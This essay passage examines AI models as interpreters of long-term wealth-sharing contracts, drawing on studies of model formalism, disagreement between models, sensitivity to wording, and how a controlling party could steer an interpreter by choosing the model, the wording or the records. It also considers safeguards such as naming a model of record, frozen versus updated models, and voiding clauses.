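An interpreter that always followed the exact wording would award the public nothing from the network. Some evidence suggests that language models tend toward such literal readings. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not.

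The judges had done roughly the reverse. According to Arbel and Hoffman's summary of the original experiment, a legally irrelevant change of defendant shifted the rate at which judges upheld the decision by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner calls the AI "a formalist" and describes the same pattern in further experiments.

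This consistency is useful if the rule is good. But the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes the study's main point that an apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. Reading "10% of the company's profits" literally in 2050 would produce such an outcome. However, GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, so its results don't show how current models would decide.

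Other models have shown the opposite tendency. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available models on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Each model judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On average, all five favored broad readings over narrow ones, though the preference varied with the rule.

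The five models often disagreed with one another. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was over 85% for a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is about as vague as a promise that AI wealth will "benefit all of humanity".

He and colleagues then gave the models 12 methods, adapted from legal practice, for reading the five most disputed rules. For each rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method. Some methods helped with one rule but not another. Drafters should therefore state a method in the contract and test it on the actual clause.

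The same researchers propose rewriting a rule until readers who use different methods agree on how it applies, even in the hardest cases. Before anyone signs, drafters could test and rewrite "10% of the company's profits" in this way, using a break-up, a nationalisation and a network that allocates computing power as the hard cases. If the readers' answers were split between 0, 2.5 and 6 units, the parties would know which words to define.

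### Consistent but wrong

Agreement among interpreters doesn't show that they are right. If every model applied the rule "the company owes nothing" in the same way, He and colleagues' measure of disagreement would be zero.

Different models can also make the same mistake. In the test on 119 contracts, all six models failed on the same five, and on two they all chose the same wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all six failing on even one contract would have been about 1 in 2,000. The five hidden clauses all seem to have reversed a usual practice. One let a company transfer its licence to anyone without asking the licensor.

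Asking the same model again may not help either. One of the three original contracts required a drinks company to pay for surplus bottles that a supplier had made in response to the company's forecast. In 84 runs the models correctly predicted that the company had to pay, but when Arbel and Hoffman asked what price the supplier could charge, every run was wrong. In 81 of them the model chose the price listed in the contract's first section, although the hidden clause set a different one. An AI interpreting the 2027 promise might likewise look up the reported figure for "profits" and return zero every time.

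The majority vote in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* removes random errors but not shared ones. Models trained before the economy changed would all have learned from a world in which large companies report profits. Fifty of them could agree about the network because they all rely on that outdated assumption.

### How a controller can steer an honest interpreter

Even if nobody can secretly modify the interpreter, the controller may be able to choose which model answers. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes an experiment with Matthew Krzus in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to advise breaking a contract when a more profitable offer arrived and the other side could receive full compensation. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. All the models correctly calculated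 when a breach would pay, so their arithmetic does not explain the difference.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may give different advice. Even so, a controller that could pick the model after a dispute began would have an advantage. Rizner therefore suggests naming a "model of record" in advance, and Arbel and Hoffman suggest a similar "choice of model" clause. Both sides could then ask the named model about the contract's gaps before signing. The beneficiaries' representative should run the same tests as the company, because a company that tested alone might discover that the model would release an affiliate from its obligations and not disclose this.

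The wording of the question also affects the model's answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models in nine wordings each. Some wordings asked whether the insurance covered the customer, and others asked whether the model agreed that it did not. Models reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

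GPT-4 matched human readers best, predicting the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint cracks and damages a sculptor's home, and her policy covers a sudden flow of "water" from inside the house. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17% of people did. The models in this study were old, most were much smaller than the leading ones, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

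More recent results are better, but models still give inconsistent verdicts in some difficult cases. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi reworded each of five contested disputes 2,000 times. Arbel and Hoffman calculate from his figures that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of rewordings for two of the disputes, but in roughly 30% to 50% for two others. In their own 2026 study, they asked models whether one party should win and, separately, whether the other should. The two answers were consistent about 85% of the time.

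A controller that can try many wordings can turn random errors into a bias. In the earlier worked example, an unbiased interpreter with a typical error of 0.2 would have an average loss of 0.04, less than the best floor's 0.054. But the controller could ask the question in ten ways and submit only the lowest answer. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, that answer would be 0.31 too low on average, and the loss would rise to about 0.11, twice the floor's. If the beneficiaries could submit the highest of their own ten answers and the contract used the midpoint, the two biases would cancel.

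The controller can also steer the result through its records. If the network described its 35 units of construction as "essential maintenance", an interpreter with no other information would reduce the payment from 6 units to 2.5. Arbel and Hoffman recommend that whoever submits a model's answer disclose the model, its version, the question, the settings and any tools it could use, so that the other side can repeat the query or run its own. This works for a dispute about wording, because both sides have the contract, but not when only one side has the facts, as Argentina's creditors found when they asked for the statistics office's working files. The interpreter would need direct access to the network's records of how it used its computing power.

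A controller may also gain by asking early. In 2035, when the network has only one unit of computing power, the controller might ask whether "profits" means only what the owners take for themselves. The beneficiaries would have little reason to spend money contesting the point. If the answer were yes and became a precedent, they would be losing 3.5 units a year by 2050.

Forethought's March 2026 paper proposes fixing most of these choices in advance. In its example, two people make a deal that depends on the answer to an open moral question. They agree to use a future model from a developer they both roughly trust, and settle the question's wording and the date for asking it. They can also require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The model then rules for one of them or cancels the deal.

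The paper concedes that the parties would have to negotiate which model to use and what to ask it. A promise to share wealth is harder still, because nobody in 2027 could write a question about a network not yet imagined. The parties could instead agree on a general question, such as "What would the signatories have agreed if they had foreseen the following situation?" Each side would then submit its own description of the situation, so that the controller's would not be the only one.

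### Frozen and updated models

Parties who name an AI model in a contract must also decide what happens when its developer releases a new version. Arbel and Hoffman would apply the presumption used for industry standards, where a reference without a date usually includes later revisions. Parties who want the version that existed at signing would have to say so, and should keep their own copy in case the developer withdraws it.

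| | Frozen at signing | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties can test before signing | The model that will decide | Only its predecessor |
| Knowledge of the new economy | Whatever later briefings contain | Learned in training |
| Likely meaning of "profits" | The meaning in 2027 | Possibly the meaning in 2050 |
| Easiest way to steer it | Write the briefing | Wait for a favourable version |

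A frozen model is more predictable, but it would have to learn about decades of change from a briefing. If the controller wrote the briefing, it could describe the network in terms that made the old promise seem irrelevant.

An updated model would understand the network better, but it might no longer interpret the promise as the drafters did. By 2050 most people might use "profit" only for cash paid to owners, and a model trained on their writing could adopt that meaning. A controller that ran much of the economy would also produce many of the reports and accounts used to train later models, so it could openly influence how those models interpret the word without modifying any of them.

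According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, how to distinguish this kind of drift from a proper response to new information depends on the original goal. For the 2027 promise, what counts as profit should change if the interpreter learns that the network allocates computing power, but not if it learns that people now use the word "profit" differently.

The parties could have an updated model investigate the network and explain how it worked. Several frozen copies would then decide how the original purpose applied, after receiving the explanation in different orders. The parties could also attach a set of solved cases to the contract and accept a new version only if it reached the same answers. A new version could pass this test and still be wrong about an unfamiliar case, but failing it would be a good reason to keep the old one.

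### Voiding clauses, caps and renegotiation

Forethought also worries that people may sign deals before they are wise enough to judge them. One safeguard would let a future AI model, agreed on in advance, void a deal if a party had seriously misjudged it given what people could have known at the time. Regret about how things turned out would not be enough. The paper leaves open who would make that distinction and by what standard.

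Voiding is a reasonable remedy for a wager, since either side may turn out to need it. A promise to share AI wealth usually requires only the controller to pay, so cancelling it would always help the controller. The network's directors could sincerely argue that basing the promise on profits in 2027 was foolish, and an impartial model might reach the same conclusion. Letting the model replace a badly chosen base for the payments would be safer than letting it cancel the promise.

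Another safeguard would stop people from committing more than, say, 10% of their claim on future resources. Forethought points to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. If a claim on AI wealth eventually paid $10,000 a year, someone who had sold the permitted 10% would still receive $9,000. The cap would protect beneficiaries from selling too much too early, but it would also stop people in urgent need from raising more money.

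The paper's third suggestion is to negotiate in stages. The first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and commit the parties to discuss the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But Forethought warns that a party that grew stronger would get better terms in the next stage, and that the parties might race to gain strength before the deadline.

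People who lost their economic leverage during the first 20 years might get nothing in the second stage. To protect them, the contract could keep the old terms in force, and extend them to new resources, until the beneficiaries' representative agreed to a change. The interpreter would then have to apply those terms to an economy that resembled the original one less each year.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that rival powers could enforce such deals, and it favours gradually allowing the most promising ones. It admits that any of its safeguards could fail and that human leaders may find the AI-based mechanisms too strange or untested to trust. Leaders could test an AI interpreter now by giving it old disputes with the outcome removed, such as the Robinson annuities or Argentina's change of base year. Both cases are probably in current models' training data, so a fair test would need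 unpublished disputes.
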